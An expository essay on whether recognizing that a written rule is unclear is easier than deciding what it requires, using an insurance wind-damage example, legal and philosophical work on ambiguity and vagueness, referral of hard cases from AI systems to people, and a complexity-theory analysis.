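# Whether recognizing that a rule is unclear is easier than deciding what it requires

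## What recognizing and deciding an unclear case involve

Organizations increasingly let AI systems apply written rules, such as the terms of an insurance policy, a platform's content standards or a list of principles for the system's own conduct. Many cases are easy, but in others careful people read the same words and reach opposite answers. A designer who foresees this can have the system pass such cases to a person. Handschuh, Wiegand and Raichle (2026) call one version of this "division by competence" in *Hybrid AI Patterns*, a catalogue of ways to couple language models with executable rules. In this version, the rules decide what they can, and whatever they leave unknown or in conflict goes to a model or a person.

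Referring a case to a person takes a different ability from deciding it. Recognition means judging that a case is hard, without saying how it should come out, while resolution means deciding how it comes out under the rule. Referral helps only if the system recognizes hard cases more reliably than it decides them. If it decides them as well as a person would, the person adds nothing. If it cannot tell which cases are hard, it refers the wrong ones, or none, and decides the rest itself. Whether recognition is easier than resolution depends on how much one asks of each.

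### One policy and three claims

*Predicting consensus in legal document interpretation* (Waldon, Brodsky and colleagues, 2023), a study of how people read contracts, includes an example about a man named Tom. His home insurance covers wind damage, which the policy defines as "damage from wind speeds of at least 55 mph". Tom lives near a large lake, and one day winds above that speed blow across it. In one version of the story, the wind damages his roof. In another, Tom is working on the roof in the wind when his phone rings loudly and startles him, and he drops a heavy toolbox, which damages the roof. In the third, the wind drives waves into the house, and the waves damage the roof.

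The waves are an unclear case because the word "from", as Waldon and colleagues note, fits both near and remote causes. A reading is a way of understanding a rule that yields an answer for the case at hand, and here there are two. On the direct reading, the wind itself must do the damage. On the remote reading, the wind need only set off the events that do the damage. On both readings, the answer is yes for the wind-torn roof and no for the toolbox. For the waves, the answer is no on the direct reading and yes on the remote reading.

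Interpretive indeterminacy occurs when reasonable readings of a rule give opposite answers for a case and nothing in the rule or its accepted methods of interpretation settles which is right. Such a case is a hard case, and any other is a clear case. The wave claim is hard partly by stipulation, since a real policy would have other clauses, perhaps one on flooding, that might settle it. The word "from" is just as open in the toolbox claim, but there it doesn't affect the answer. So a system has to look at the rule and the facts together and can't just scan the policy once for ambiguous words. The legal philosopher H.L.A. Hart made a similar point with a rule banning vehicles from a park, which Caputo (2024) retells in *Rules, Cases, and Reasoning*. The ban has a settled core, which includes cars, and a disputed fringe, which includes bicycles, baby strollers and an ambulance on its way to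 a heart attack.

Most such trouble comes from ambiguity, where an expression has two or more distinct meanings, as "bank" does, or from vagueness, where it has one meaning with unclear borders. In Tom's policy "damage" is vague, because a missing roof is damage and a speck of dust is not, but a slightly lifted shingle lies somewhere between. "From" is harder to classify. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Ambiguity* (2011) describes several tests, including one in which you join two uses of a word in a single sentence and check whether the result sounds odd. "The colours and the feathers are light" sounds odd because "light" means pale for the colours and not heavy for the feathers. "The damage to the roof and the cellar is from the wind" sounds fine even if the wind tore the roof and the waves flooded the cellar, which suggests that "from" has one broad meaning and is not ambiguous.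 The entry warns that such tests give no firm answers. The classification hardly matters for Tom, because readers can still disagree over whether a wind policy that uses "from" pays for wave damage.

Ambiguity or vagueness does not by itself make a case hard. The word "bank" has more than one meaning, but its meaning is clear when someone deposits a check at a bank. Ambiguity and vagueness also often occur together. Gur-Arieh, Wang and Fazelpour (2026) observe in *Ambiguity Collapse by LLMs* that even after a reader decides "harmful" means emotional harm, it can remain unclear whether a particular case qualifies.

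Underspecification, unlike ambiguity, means that the question is clear but a fact needed to compute the answer is missing. For example, the wind tore off Tom's roof, but nobody measured the wind speed. Li, Kim and Wang (2025), in *QuestBench*, distinguish the two problems by the step at which they arise. A solver first turns a request into variables and constraints, and then solves for the unknown. Ambiguity arises at the first step, when one request could become several problems, each with its own answer, and underspecification arises at the second, when there is one problem with a missing value. In their example, Janet had some eggs and ate one. The number left is y = x₀ − x₁, with x₁ = 1, and nobody can find y without x₀, the number she started with. *LHAW* (2026), a study of long tasks with details removed, makes the same distinction.

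Usage of "underspecification" varies. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy uses "under-specification" for general wording, as when someone with three sisters mentions visiting "one of my sisters". *Can LLMs help find Ambiguities in Protocol Specifications?* (2026) applies the word to technical documents that are silent, or open to incompatible readings, about a message their own syntax permits. The missing-fact sense is the useful one for a system that refers cases, because the designer can then work out whom to ask. A weather station can settle the claim with the unmeasured wind, but no measurement can settle the wave claim, which depends on how "from" is read. A rule engine of the kind that Handschuh and colleagues use can return "unknown" when a fact is missing, so it recognizes underspecification with almost no extra work. It would not flag the wave claim as unclear, because whoever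 wrote the executable rule had already chosen a reading of "from".

### A reader in doubt, and readers without doubt

According to *Do LLMs Know What to Ask and When?* (2026), ambiguity "tends to declare itself" because the competing readings are present in the request. That is true for a reader who sees both. In *Pernicious Ambiguity in Contracts and Statutes* (2004), the legal scholar Lawrence Solan pointed out that lawyers use "ambiguous" in two senses without noticing the switch. Sometimes they mean that a single reader can see two readings of a passage, and sometimes that different readers understand it differently, though each may see only one.

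Solan's "pernicious ambiguity" occurs when everyone in a dispute finds the text clear but each assigns it a different meaning. Tom knows that a storm wrecked his roof, the insurer's adjuster sees water damage, and each, if asked alone, would say the policy is clear. Solan argues that such a document is less clear than one whose ambiguity people notice, because communication has broken down entirely. Farnsworth, Guzior and Malani (2010), in *Ambiguity about Ambiguity*, ask whether a judge who calls a text "ambiguous" is reporting their own uncertainty or predicting that ordinary readers would disagree.

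The choice changes what recognition requires. Doubt within one reader is open to introspection. Disagreement between readers is a fact about other people, and a system has to learn or simulate it. He, Nadeem and colleagues (2025), in *Statutory Construction and Interpretation for Artificial Intelligence*, simulate it. They define a set of reasonable interpreters, whose strategies must rely on the text, have legal or practical support and reason without contradiction, and they measure how far the interpreters' verdicts on a case spread. The measure is Shannon entropy. For yes-or-no verdicts, with a share p voting yes, it is

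H = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p).

In one of their setups, a language model judges each case under twelve strategies adapted from legal interpretation, some narrow and some broad. H is 0 if all twelve verdicts agree, about 0.41 if one differs from the rest, and 1, its maximum, if they split evenly. The model would presumably reject Tom's wave claim under the narrow strategies and approve it under the broad ones.

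Disagreement is still only evidence that a case is unclear. Someone who misreads the story and pays the toolbox claim has not made that claim a hard case. The lexicographer Bryan Garner, in *Ambiguity in Law*, accepts that judges and lawyers can simply be mistaken, but he gives weight to disagreement that persists among careful readers. He describes a familiar progression in which a trial court finds that a text unambiguously means X, an appeals court that it unambiguously means Y, and the highest court that it unambiguously means Z. He allows that the highest court may well be right, but the text was still not as clear as all three courts maintained.

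### Grades of recognition and resolution

Recognizing that a rule is unclear comes in three grades. The lowest is sensing that something is unclear, as when an adjuster pauses over the wave claim but could not say why. A better adjuster can name the rival readings, that "from" includes remote causes or that it doesn't. The most demanding grade is establishing that no reading prevails, which requires weighing each against the wording, the purpose of the policy and the accepted methods of interpretation. According to Garner, textualist judges often reserve the word "ambiguous" for this last condition, where several readings remain possible after every accepted tool has been applied.

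Resolution also has grades. The system might give any defensible answer, meaning one that some reasonable reading supports; the best-justified answer; or the answer that an authority would give, such as the court that would hear Tom's appeal. The table compares the grades for a case that really is hard.

| | Any defensible answer | The best-justified answer | The answer an authority would give |
|---|---|---|---|
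| **Sensing that something is unclear** | Deciding is easier | Recognizing is easier | Recognizing is usually easier, unless the authority follows a known default |
| **Naming the rival readings** | Deciding is easier, since one reading is enough | Recognizing is usually easier, since listing comes before ranking | Depends on how predictable the authority is |
| **Establishing that none wins** | Deciding is far easier | About equal, since both need the same weighing | Either may be possible without the other |

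In the column for defensible answers, a coin toss cannot fail on a hard case, because both yes and no are defensible. Deciding in this weak sense is therefore trivial on the cases where recognition matters most. A system can give a defensible answer to every hard case without recognizing that any of them is hard.

If deciding a case means finding the best-justified answer, then sensing that the rule is unclear is easier than deciding, because a moment's doubt takes less effort than fully weighing the readings. But establishing that no reading is best takes the same work as looking for the best one, since it requires weighing the readings and finding that they tie.

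Some authorities decide unclear cases by a fixed default. *How Clear is "Clear"?*, an article in the Virginia Law Review, distinguishes evidence rules, which guide a court's search for what a statute means, from decision rules, which determine what the court does if the meaning is still uncertain after that search. In contract law, the principle of *contra proferentem* works much like a decision rule: unclear terms are read in favor of the party that did not draft them. A court that applies it to the wave claim finds the wording unclear and rules that Tom gets paid, without deciding what "from" means. The only difficult step in such a case is recognizing that the wording is unclear, because applying the default is mechanical.

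So people who disagree about whether hard cases are easier to spot than to decide may both be right, because they may mean different things by spotting and deciding. One may count a pause like the adjuster's as spotting a hard case, and only finding the best-justified answer as deciding it. The other may require proof of a tie before a case counts as spotted, but accept any answer a reasonable reader could defend as a decision.

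### Four senses of "easier"

"Easier" is also ambiguous, and can mean requiring less computation. A brief doubt might require little, but the entropy measure of He and colleagues requires more, because with twelve strategies it takes twelve resolutions to recognize a single unclear case.

Recognizing that a rule is unclear can take less information than deciding what it requires. An adjuster can sense trouble in the wave claim with only the one sentence of the policy, the facts and a good command of English. Deciding the claim well would also call for the rest of the policy and any court rulings on similar wording. This advantage disappears at the highest grade of recognition, because an unread clause about flooding could turn the supposed tie into a clear refusal.

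For referral, the most important sense of "easier" is "with fewer errors", but this is hard to measure because an error rate requires an answer key. By definition, the rule provides no key for deciding a hard case. A tester can score answers against what some authority decided, or accept any defensible answer, in which case every system scores perfectly. The key for recognition is also open to dispute, because it depends on someone's judgment about which readings are reasonable. If a system recognizes 80 percent of hard cases and decides 60 percent of them "correctly", the two figures may not be comparable.

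Deciding an unclear case also requires authority or a value judgment, which has little to do with skill. On Hart's view, as Caputo presents it, an interpreter must exercise discretion in a truly indeterminate case, and looks beyond the words to goals and social context. Gur-Arieh and colleagues describe fixing the meaning of a contested term as an exercise of power that courts and legislatures ordinarily answer for in public. An adjuster or a program may have no standing to settle what "from" means for every policyholder, but may still be well placed to report that the wording leaves the question open. So even a system that would decide very well has a reason to refer the case.

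Recognizing that a rule is unclear also involves some authority, though, because the finding has consequences. Garner points out that a finding of ambiguity can let in outside evidence about a contract or lead to leniency toward a criminal defendant. He thinks this is partly why courts are so reluctant to make one. Under *contra proferentem*, whoever calls the wave claim unclear has in effect decided it.

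### Misses and false alarms

A system that flags hard cases can make two kinds of error. A miss occurs when it treats a hard case as clear, and a false alarm when it treats a clear case as hard. If the system misses the wave claim, it pays or refuses it without flagging it, and nobody learns that the case was hard. Gur-Arieh and colleagues argue that language models often settle on a single reading in this way, without saying so. A false alarm on the toolbox wastes a reviewer's time.

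Counting only one kind of error can make a useless system look good. If 50 of 1,000 claims are hard, a system that flags every claim misses none of the hard ones, but it raises 950 false alarms and the reviewer learns nothing about which claims are hard. Flagging a random fifth of the claims is no more informative, because it catches about 10 hard claims along with 190 clear ones, the same 5 percent share of hard claims as in the whole set. To recognize hard claims at all, a system must flag them at a higher rate than clear ones. If it flags 40 of the 50 hard claims and 95 of the 950 clear ones, the reviewer gets 135 claims, about 30 percent of them hard, and the system misses 10 hard claims.

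A designer can trade one error for the other by moving the threshold at which the system refers a case. *The Differential Reasoning Router* (2026), which describes a system for labelling e-commerce data, sets that threshold according to how much reviewer time is available, and found steep gains in accuracy from small amounts of human review. Random referral would have produced only a proportional gain, so the system must have selected cases better than chance. The cases it selected were not necessarily unclear, however, because a threshold tuned for accuracy picks out the cases the system is likely to get wrong, and a weak system gets many clear cases wrong.

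There is also no sharp line between hard and clear cases for the threshold to match. By the usual legal formula, a text is ambiguous if it has more than one reasonable interpretation, but "reasonable", as Garner remarks, is itself vague. *How Clear is “Clear”?* takes a relaxed view of this, holding that to call a text clear is to call it clear enough for present purposes, and purposes differ. Anyone counting the unclear cases a system misses must first decide where to draw the line, and two testers who draw it in different places will give the same system different scores.

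## The argument that recognition needs less, and the argument that it needs more

An adjuster may need only a minute to see that "from" might or might not cover Tom's waves, and then a week to work out whether the insurer should pay. This suggests that recognition is easier than deciding. But another adjuster may refuse the claim within a minute, the same answer a court would later give, without ever noticing that the policy was unclear. This suggests that deciding is easier. In both arguments, deciding means finding the best-justified answer or the one a court would give, not just any defensible one.

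### Why recognition might need less

1. To recognize a hard case, it is enough to find two reasonable readings that give opposite answers.
2. To decide the case, one must also weigh those readings against each other.
3. Weighing them takes value judgments and the authority to make them, while reporting that they conflict takes neither.
4. Hard cases tend to lie away from the typical cases of a rule, and one can notice this without interpreting the rule closely.

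If all this is true, recognition takes less than resolution, and a system might recognize hard cases well even if it decides them badly.

An adjuster who has found both the direct and the remote reading of the wave claim can refer it without choosing between them. But a case with two respectable readings is not hard if one is clearly better. Garner mentions a famous lawsuit over whether "chicken" meant only young broilers or also older stewing hens. A dictionary might give both meanings, and other evidence could still settle which one applied. He also notes that courts often call a losing interpretation plausible but decline to call it reasonable enough to make the text ambiguous. So finding two readings identifies cases that may be hard, and some of them will turn out to be clear.

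Anyone who weighs two readings of a rule must first have found them, so recognizing that the rule is unclear takes less work than carefully deciding what it requires. But people often decide without weighing anything. An adjuster who thinks only of the direct reading and refuses the claim will agree with a court that adopts that reading, but will have missed that the case was hard. Imagine 100 hard claims, 70 of which a court would decide by the reading that first comes to mind. A reader who always goes with that reading decides 70 correctly and recognizes none as hard. A more careful reader who finds the second reading half the time still recognizes only 50. People and systems therefore don't necessarily make fewer errors when recognizing that a rule is unclear than when deciding what it requires.

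Deciding an unclear case also affects other people. On Hart's view, as Caputo presents it, a decision at the fringe of a rule becomes a precedent, and later interpreters infer the rule's meaning from the pattern of precedents. A court that rejects Tom's claim weakens the next lakeside owner's claim, while an adjuster's note that "from" is unclear binds nobody. In *Metis AI*, an essay on computer-based tasks that resist automation, Li (2026) argues that when people interpret the same information in conflicting ways, only negotiation among them can reduce the conflict.

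A lack of authority doesn't make a case harder to decide well. Value judgments matter more, since someone who can't weigh protecting policyholders against keeping premiums predictable may well decide the claim badly. Recognizing that a rule is unclear also involves values, because calling a reading reasonable means that a fair-minded person could hold it. Still, someone who sympathizes with Tom can agree with someone who sympathizes with the insurer that both readings are reasonable, even if they disagree about which should win. That agreement can easily break down when finding the wording unclear decides the claim, as it does under *contra proferentem*, because the insurer then has a reason to deny that the remote reading is reasonable. Flagging the wording privately to a reviewer creates less of that pressure.

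### Typical and untypical cases

Typicality is the easiest cue to use. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science's *Vagueness* contrasts a car, which is clearly a vehicle, with an elevator, about which people disagree. People can notice that an elevator is an atypical vehicle without having a theory of vehicles. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Vagueness* gives a reason to expect trouble with unfamiliar cases, because it says people leave criteria undeveloped where they see no need for a decision. Whoever wrote Tom's policy was presumably thinking of roofs and fences and had no reason to mention waves.

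But the toolbox is at least as odd a case of wind damage as the waves are, and it is a clear case. It lies so far from the typical ones that every reasonable reading excludes it. Hard cases lie at a middle distance. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science illustrates this with "tall", using a cut-off that varies in a bell curve around 180 cm with a standard deviation of 5 cm. If each speaker has a cut-off of this kind, the share who would call a man of height x tall is

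P(x) = Φ((x − 180)/5),

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. The share is about 2 percent at 170 cm, 50 percent at 180, 84 percent at 185 and 98 percent at 190. Disagreement peaks in the middle and fades on both sides. A system that flagged every man who differed much from a typical tall man would catch the man of 180 cm, along with every short man.

To do better, the system must distinguish cases that are moderately far from the typical one from cases that are very far from it, so it must know roughly where the word stops applying. It would have to know that "from" might cover wind that acts through waves, but can't cover a toolbox that Tom dropped because his phone rang. Knowing this is already a rough kind of interpretation. Typicality can identify, with little effort, the claims that an insurer should obviously pay, but it doesn't separate the hard claims from those the insurer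 should obviously refuse.

### The cost of a wrong flag

The lower cost of a wrong flag, compared with a wrong decision, has no bearing on which task is harder, though it can sound like part of this argument. Suppose a review costs $30, a wrong decision costs $3,000, and reviewers are always right. Referring a claim then saves money on average whenever the system has more than a 1 percent chance of deciding it wrongly. If the system errs on 5 percent of claims and can't identify which ones, it should refer all of them. The low cost of review would justify this even though the system can't recognize hard cases at all.

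Flagging a rule as unclear can also do harm. An older Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry on vagueness describes a balance between the risk of pursuing questions nobody can answer and the risk of abandoning questions somebody could. The current entry has examples of the second risk. One can find where a snake's tail begins by tracing down from the rib cage, though the question sounds unanswerable. Many physicists stopped asking whether heat is the absence of cold, or cold the absence of heat, after Ernst Mach ridiculed the riddle as indeterminate. A flag that sends the wave claim to a diligent reviewer takes some of the reviewer's time, but Tom could lose a valid claim if everyone stops reading the policy because of the flag.

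### Why recognition might need as much, or more

1. A case is hard only if both readings are reasonable, so recognizing it means knowing what competent interpreters would accept.
2. A case is hard only if nothing settles it, so recognizing it means excluding every decisive reason, including those that nobody has thought of yet.
3. An interpreter too weak to find the second reading will miss the case as well as decide it badly.

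On these premises, recognition takes at least as much skill as resolution.

Without the word "reasonable", nearly every case would be hard. Someone could read "damage from wind speeds of at least 55 mph" as damage that happens while such winds are blowing, and the policy would then cover Tom's toolbox. An adjuster dismisses this reading because competent speakers don't use "from" that way, which is a judgment about other people. Such judgments are easy to get wrong. Waldon and colleagues wrote their unclear stories by constructing two interpretations that they found plausible. For a few policies, readers answered the unclear story much as they answered the two supposedly clear ones, which the researchers attribute to their own false consensus bias.

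Language models had trouble with the same stories. In *Prompting from the bench*, Purushothama, Min and colleagues (2025) gave 15 models all 138 stories, with the question worded nine ways. One wording asked whether the insurance covers the person, another whether it does not, and another whether the model disagrees that the person is covered. The models' conclusions changed with the wording and correlated at best moderately with human readers' conclusions. GPT-4, the only closed model tested, is far behind current systems, so the result may not hold for those. Still, it shows that a model can use "from" fluently without reliably matching how other readers understand it.

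But deciding often requires the same knowledge. If the policy means whatever ordinary readers take it to mean, an adjuster who decides the wave claim must predict which side most readers would take, and one who only has to recognize that the claim is hard must predict whether they would split. Recognition is easier when readers are almost evenly split, while deciding is easier near the border with the clear cases. Suppose an adjuster can estimate, to within 10 points, the share of readers who favor paying, and calls a case hard if that share is between 20 and 80 percent. If the true share is 52 percent, the estimate falls between 42 and 62, so the adjuster can tell that the case is hard but not which side leads. If the true share is 78 percent, the estimate falls between 68 and 88, so the adjuster can tell which side leads but not whether the case is hard.

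### Doubt and indeterminacy

The premise about excluding unknown reasons rests on a point about morality, art and law that the legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin made in *Objectivity and Truth* (1996). Dworkin argued that many philosophers confuse indeterminacy with uncertainty when they assume by default that a question has no right answer if neither side has a convincing case. A person who is uncertain whether a statement is true or false can still believe that it must be one or the other, while someone who calls it indeterminate denies that. Because the two positions differ, they can't both be the default. The default is uncertainty, which requires only a failure to be persuaded. The Harvard Political Review's *Grasping at the Grail*, a review of his later book *Justice for Hedgehogs*, quotes him as saying that a person whom neither side convinces may declare uncertainty "without more ado".

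Indeterminacy, by contrast, is a positive claim and needs its own support, which Dworkin describes as "a reason for thinking that there are no reasons" on either side. For example, he considered Picasso a greater artist than Braque, and was ready to defend that judgment by citing Picasso's originality and range. But he held that neither Picasso nor Beethoven was greater, and that they weren't exactly equal either. He based this on the view that artistic achievement is a response to a particular tradition and allows only rough comparisons across traditions. The difficulty of comparing the two would not have been enough to support his conclusion. In law too, he argued, the lack of a conclusive argument doesn't show that neither side has the better case. Anyone who says that neither does is making a legal claim and needs a theory of law to support it.

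An adjuster who has found both readings of "from" and can't choose between them can therefore say that she is uncertain. To say that the policy leaves the wave claim open, she needs grounds for thinking that nothing she has overlooked would settle it. If the hail clause of the same policy covers damage "directly from" hail, for example, the absence of "directly" from the wind clause favors the remote reading, whether or not she has noticed it. She can stop looking for a second reading once she finds one, but a search to rule out every such argument has no obvious end. This difference can also be stated precisely in computational terms.

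Tormin, in *A Reply to Ronald Dworkin's Critique of Moral Skepticism*, objects that Dworkin sets an unequal burden. On Dworkin's view, someone who examines the arguments and finds one side convincing may conclude that it is right, but someone who examines them just as carefully and becomes convinced that neither side's arguments are good enough may conclude only that she is uncertain. Tormin agrees that any verdict before such an examination would be rash, but he thinks that afterward a verdict of indeterminacy is as legitimate as a verdict for either side. He quotes the philosopher Joseph Raz, who thought that failing to find conclusive reasons "even after due investigation" can sometimes justify concluding that the options can't be ranked.

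Tormin seems right about the standard of proof. An adjuster who pays a claim doesn't have to rule out every unknown argument against paying it, and she shouldn't face a stricter test when she calls the claim open. But this doesn't make recognition easy, because due investigation of the wave claim takes the same work as a careful decision.

Defenders of referral would do better to accept Dworkin's distinction and claim only uncertainty. A system's flag on the wave claim can express doubt without implying that the policy has no answer, and by Dworkin's account doubt needs no further support. The reviewer can then find the hail clause. As Dworkin points out, uncertainty is a reason to hold back and think further, whereas someone convinced that a question has no answer has no such reason. So a reviewer who receives a flag of doubt should investigate, while one who trusts a finding of indeterminacy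 should stop and choose, or apply a default.

If a flag means only doubt, though, its significance depends on the ability of whoever raises it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy distinguishes relative borderline cases, which a given method can't settle, from absolute ones, which no method can settle. People may be unable to tell by looking whether a boy is obese, but his mother can calculate his body mass index and, if that is inconclusive, consult a weight-for-height chart. A weak system will flag many relative borderline cases. It may flag a routine claim because it can't interpret the word "soffit". That is fine for referral, since the reviewer presumably knows the word. But such a system has recognized the limits of its own ability, and its flags could be useful every day without showing that it can distinguish a hard case from one that is hard only for it.

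Doubt about the wording also differs from doubt about what to do. Dworkin imagines that Congress orders a statue of either Picasso or Beethoven, whichever was the greater artist. The officials in charge can't just reply that the comparison is impossible. They have to ask what Congress wanted and which statue would do more for public appreciation of the arts, and those reasons may favor one artist. Likewise, an insurer must either pay Tom or refuse. That decision can draw on reasons well beyond the meaning of "from", which someone who is only flagging the wording as unclear can ignore.

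### Readers who see only one meaning

A system can flag its doubts only if it has them. An adjuster who thinks that "from" always means direct damage will refuse the wave claim with full confidence. If the refusal is wrong, the same gap in her understanding has caused both the bad decision and the failure to refer it, so referral fails just where Tom needs it. Caputo raises a related worry that language models, when they generate examples to illustrate a word, may by nature stay close to its core meaning. Such a model might never produce wave damage as a possible case of wind damage.

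A reader who can't find the second reading may still notice signs of trouble. An adjuster can find it odd that a wind claim is all about water, without seeing why it matters. Comparing different readers' answers can also reveal a second reading, as in the disputes Solan described, where each party sees only one. An insurer could have two adjusters decide every claim separately and refer the claims on which they differ. This takes two decisions per claim, though neither adjuster has to be especially good. It fails if both miss the same things, as two people who trained together might, or two models with similar training data. It also raises false alarms, because answers can differ through carelessness or, as Purushothama and colleagues found with their models, because of a slight change in the question. A weak interpreter's chance of recognizing hard cases therefore depends largely on whether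 other interpreters make different mistakes.

### Borderline cases of "borderline"

Even an excellent interpreter may be unsure whether a case is unclear. Twilight is the borderline between day and night, but it is also unclear when twilight begins, so some moments are borderline cases of "borderline". Philosophers call this higher-order vagueness. Insurance claims can form a similar series. A strong wind might tear off Tom's roof, throw a branch through it, topple a rotten tree onto it, or drive waves into the house. The torn roof is a clear case and the waves are a hard one, but careful adjusters may disagree about whether the claims become hard at the branch, at the tree or only at the waves.

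A middle category only moves a difficult line, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains. Adding "unclear" as an answer, to avoid drawing the line between paying and refusing, gives the system two blurry borders instead of one. It has to separate clear approvals from hard cases, and hard cases from clear refusals. On the curve for "tall", the man of 180 cm is an obvious borderline case. It is much less obvious whether the man of 185 cm is one, because 84 percent of speakers would call him tall.

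Some philosophers, including Crispin Wright, consider higher-order vagueness an illusion. They cite as evidence that ordinary speakers don't talk about "borderline borderline" cases. Defenders of the idea answer that people avoid repeating "borderline" for the same reason they avoid repeating "million", because the result is confusing, though meaningful. A designer doesn't have to settle this dispute, because even a category with blurry edges has clear cases. People who can't say exactly when twilight begins can still recognize it half an hour after sunset. The edges matter more when more cases lie near them. An insurer whose claims are mostly for torn roofs, with a few for wave damage, will have little trouble. If most claims involve branches and rotten trees, its adjusters may argue as much about which claims to refer as about what to pay. A mistake near the edge usually does little harm,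 since most readers would accept the answer anyway, but that doesn't make unclear cases easier to recognize.

Failing to recognize a borderline case may not be a mistake. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Wright concludes that there are no definite borderline cases, and the philosopher Diana Raffman offers some evidence that nobody is ever obliged to call a case borderline. For instance, a minority of fluent speakers draw a sharp line between yellow and orange. If rules work the same way, an adjuster who firmly refuses the wave claim makes no mistake by failing to flag it. The suffix "-ish" is a counterexample, because a pupil who uses "noonish" but recognizes no borderline cases of it hasn't mastered the suffix. Even if the adjuster is entitled to her own sharp line, she had a practical reason to refer the claim, because other competent readers draw the line elsewhere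 and the reviewer needed to know that.

### Which premises are open to observation

Some of these premises are not empirical. The definition of a hard case implies that two opposing readings aren't always enough. An adjuster's authority to settle what "from" means depends on her institution. Dworkin's distinction between uncertainty and indeterminacy is a matter of logic, and he and Tormin disagree about what counts as good grounds.

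A researcher could test whether finding readings is easier than weighing them by asking people to list the reasonable readings of a rule and then choose one. The researcher could score the lists against those of a large panel of careful interpreters, and the choices against later court rulings. If many people who choose badly still list the readings well, that supports the view that recognition needs less. To test the role of typicality, the researcher could rate how far each case lies from the rule's central examples and check whether careful readers disagree most at middle distances. This test must include cases like the toolbox, which are odd but clear, because otherwise any measure of oddness would seem to be good at detecting unclear cases.

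If recognizing that a rule is unclear requires knowing what others would accept, researchers could test that knowledge by asking people or models to predict how readers will split and comparing the predictions with real answers. To find out how often people overlook decisive reasons, researchers could give claims that adjusters declared open after a full investigation to new teams with more time. If the new teams often found something like the hail clause, Dworkin's caution would be justified in practice. If they rarely did, a careful search that found no decisive reason would be good evidence that a case is hard, as Raz thought.

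If weak interpreters fail at both tasks, the systems that decide worst should also overlook the largest number of unclear cases. *LegalBench* (2023), a set of legal reasoning tests for language models, includes a task that measures recognition directly. Given an insurance policy and a claim, a model must classify the claim as clearly covered, clearly not covered, or unclear. One item labeled "ambiguous" involves identity theft insurance that excludes theft "connected with the policyholder's business". A tester can compare models' misses and false alarms on such items with their accuracy on disputed claims that a court later settled. If both abilities improve together as models get stronger, referring unclear cases protects least when a model is weak. If recognition improves first, even a model that decides badly could be relied on to flag the cases it should refer.

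## A formal comparison of finding one reading and ruling out its rivals

Computational complexity theory studies how the work of solving a problem grows with its size. It has exact terms for the difference between finding a second reading and showing that none exists. One can use them to construct rules for which recognizing a hard case takes far more computation than deciding it, and others for which it takes far less.

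### P, NP and coNP

Complexity theory mostly concerns yes-or-no questions that come in different sizes, such as whether a list of n numbers contains a repeat. A question belongs to the class P if some program always answers it in polynomial time, meaning the number of steps grows no faster than a fixed power of n, such as n² or n³. Computer scientists roughly define "quickly" this way because the usual alternative is exponential growth. For n = 60, n³ is 216,000, but 2ⁿ is more than a billion billion.

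A question belongs to NP if every "yes" answer has a short proof that a program can check in polynomial time. The standard example is satisfiability, the question of whether some way of setting a list of yes-or-no variables meets every condition on another list. Take three variables, a, b and c, and four conditions:

1. a or b
2. b or not a
3. c or not b
4. not b or not c

Setting b and c to yes meets conditions 1 to 3, whatever a is. Anyone can check this in seconds, and it proves that those three conditions can be met together. But no setting meets all four. If b is no, condition 1 requires a to be yes and condition 2 requires it to be no. If b is yes, condition 3 requires c to be yes and condition 4 requires it to be no.

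This proof of a "no" is short because there are only four conditions. For long lists, no known kind of proof always stays short. The class coNP contains the questions for which every "no" answer has a short, quickly checkable proof. "Does every setting fail?" is one of these questions, because a single setting that works proves the answer is no.

Satisfiability is also NP-complete, meaning that a program can quickly translate any question in NP into one about satisfiability. A fast method for satisfiability would therefore solve everything in NP quickly. Most computer scientists think no such method exists and that NP and coNP differ, but nobody has proved either claim. The gap between checking a setting and finding one is the formal basis for the slogan that verification is easier than generation.

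### A rule as a list of choices

Suppose a rule leaves its interpreter n yes-or-no choices. A candidate reading settles all of them, so there are 2ⁿ candidates, or 1,024 for n = 10. A quick test determines which candidates are admissible, meaning reasonable enough to count, and each reading gives an outcome for the case at hand. The case is hard if admissible readings give both outcomes. In symbols, with A for the test and O for the outcome, it is hard if there are readings r and s such that

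A(r) = A(s) = yes, O(r) = pay and O(s) = refuse.

Tom's wave claim, for example, involves three choices: whether "from" includes remote causes; whether "directly", in the clause covering damage "directly from" hail, adds anything to "from"; and whether gusts count toward the limit of 55 mph. Together they give eight readings. If "from" already excludes remote causes, "directly" adds nothing to it, so a consistency test eliminates the two readings that combine a narrow "from" with a meaningful "directly". Of the remaining six, four include remote causes and so cover the wave damage, while two do not, which makes the claim hard. The choice about gusts doubles the number of readings but doesn't affect the outcome, provided the wind blew steadily above the limit.

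Courts often presume that every word in a contract has some effect. Adding that presumption to the test rules out any reading in which "directly" has no effect. Only two readings remain, and both require payment, so the claim is now clear.

Two opposed readings that both pass the test prove that a case is hard, so deciding whether a case is hard is in NP. Deciding whether it is clear is in coNP, because proving that it is clear means excluding every rival reading. With ten yes-or-no choices, a computer can do this by trying all 1,024 readings. With 60, a program that tests a billion readings per second would need more than 36 years to try them all.

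But a short proof can take a long time to find. And a program that correctly answers "Is it hard?" for every case, clear or hard, can answer "Is it clear?" just as quickly by reversing its output. So the asymmetry between NP and coNP doesn't make recognition fast.

The asymmetry affects what a reviewer can check. A system that flags the wave claim can attach the two readings, and the reviewer can confirm in a minute that both are consistent and that they conflict. A system that passes a claim as clear may have no comparably short evidence to attach. The asymmetry also affects which errors a system makes when its time is limited. If it flags a case only after finding two opposed readings, it never raises a false alarm in this model, but it misses every hard case for which it runs out of time.

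### A policy with a hidden rival

An insurance policy might have an everyday reading under which the insurer does not have to pay a certain claim. If that reading is always admissible and courts always adopt it, deciding the claim as a court would is trivial, since the answer is always to refuse. The policy may also have an unusual reading under which the insurer must pay, but that reading is admissible only if an interpreter can settle n other terms in the policy in a way that meets a list of conditions. One condition might be that "storm" includes wind without rain or "building" includes a dock, because otherwise some other clause would have no use.

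Let a, b and c stand for three such terms, with the four numbered conditions above as the list. If the policy imposes only the first three conditions, the unusual reading is admissible, with b and c set to yes, and the claim is hard. If it imposes all four, no version of the unusual reading is admissible, and the claim is clear. Three terms are easy to work through by hand, but with hundreds, finding out whether a rival exists amounts to solving a satisfiability problem. A program that quickly recognized every hard case of this kind could quickly solve any problem in NP, while a program that just printed "refuse" would decide all of them correctly.

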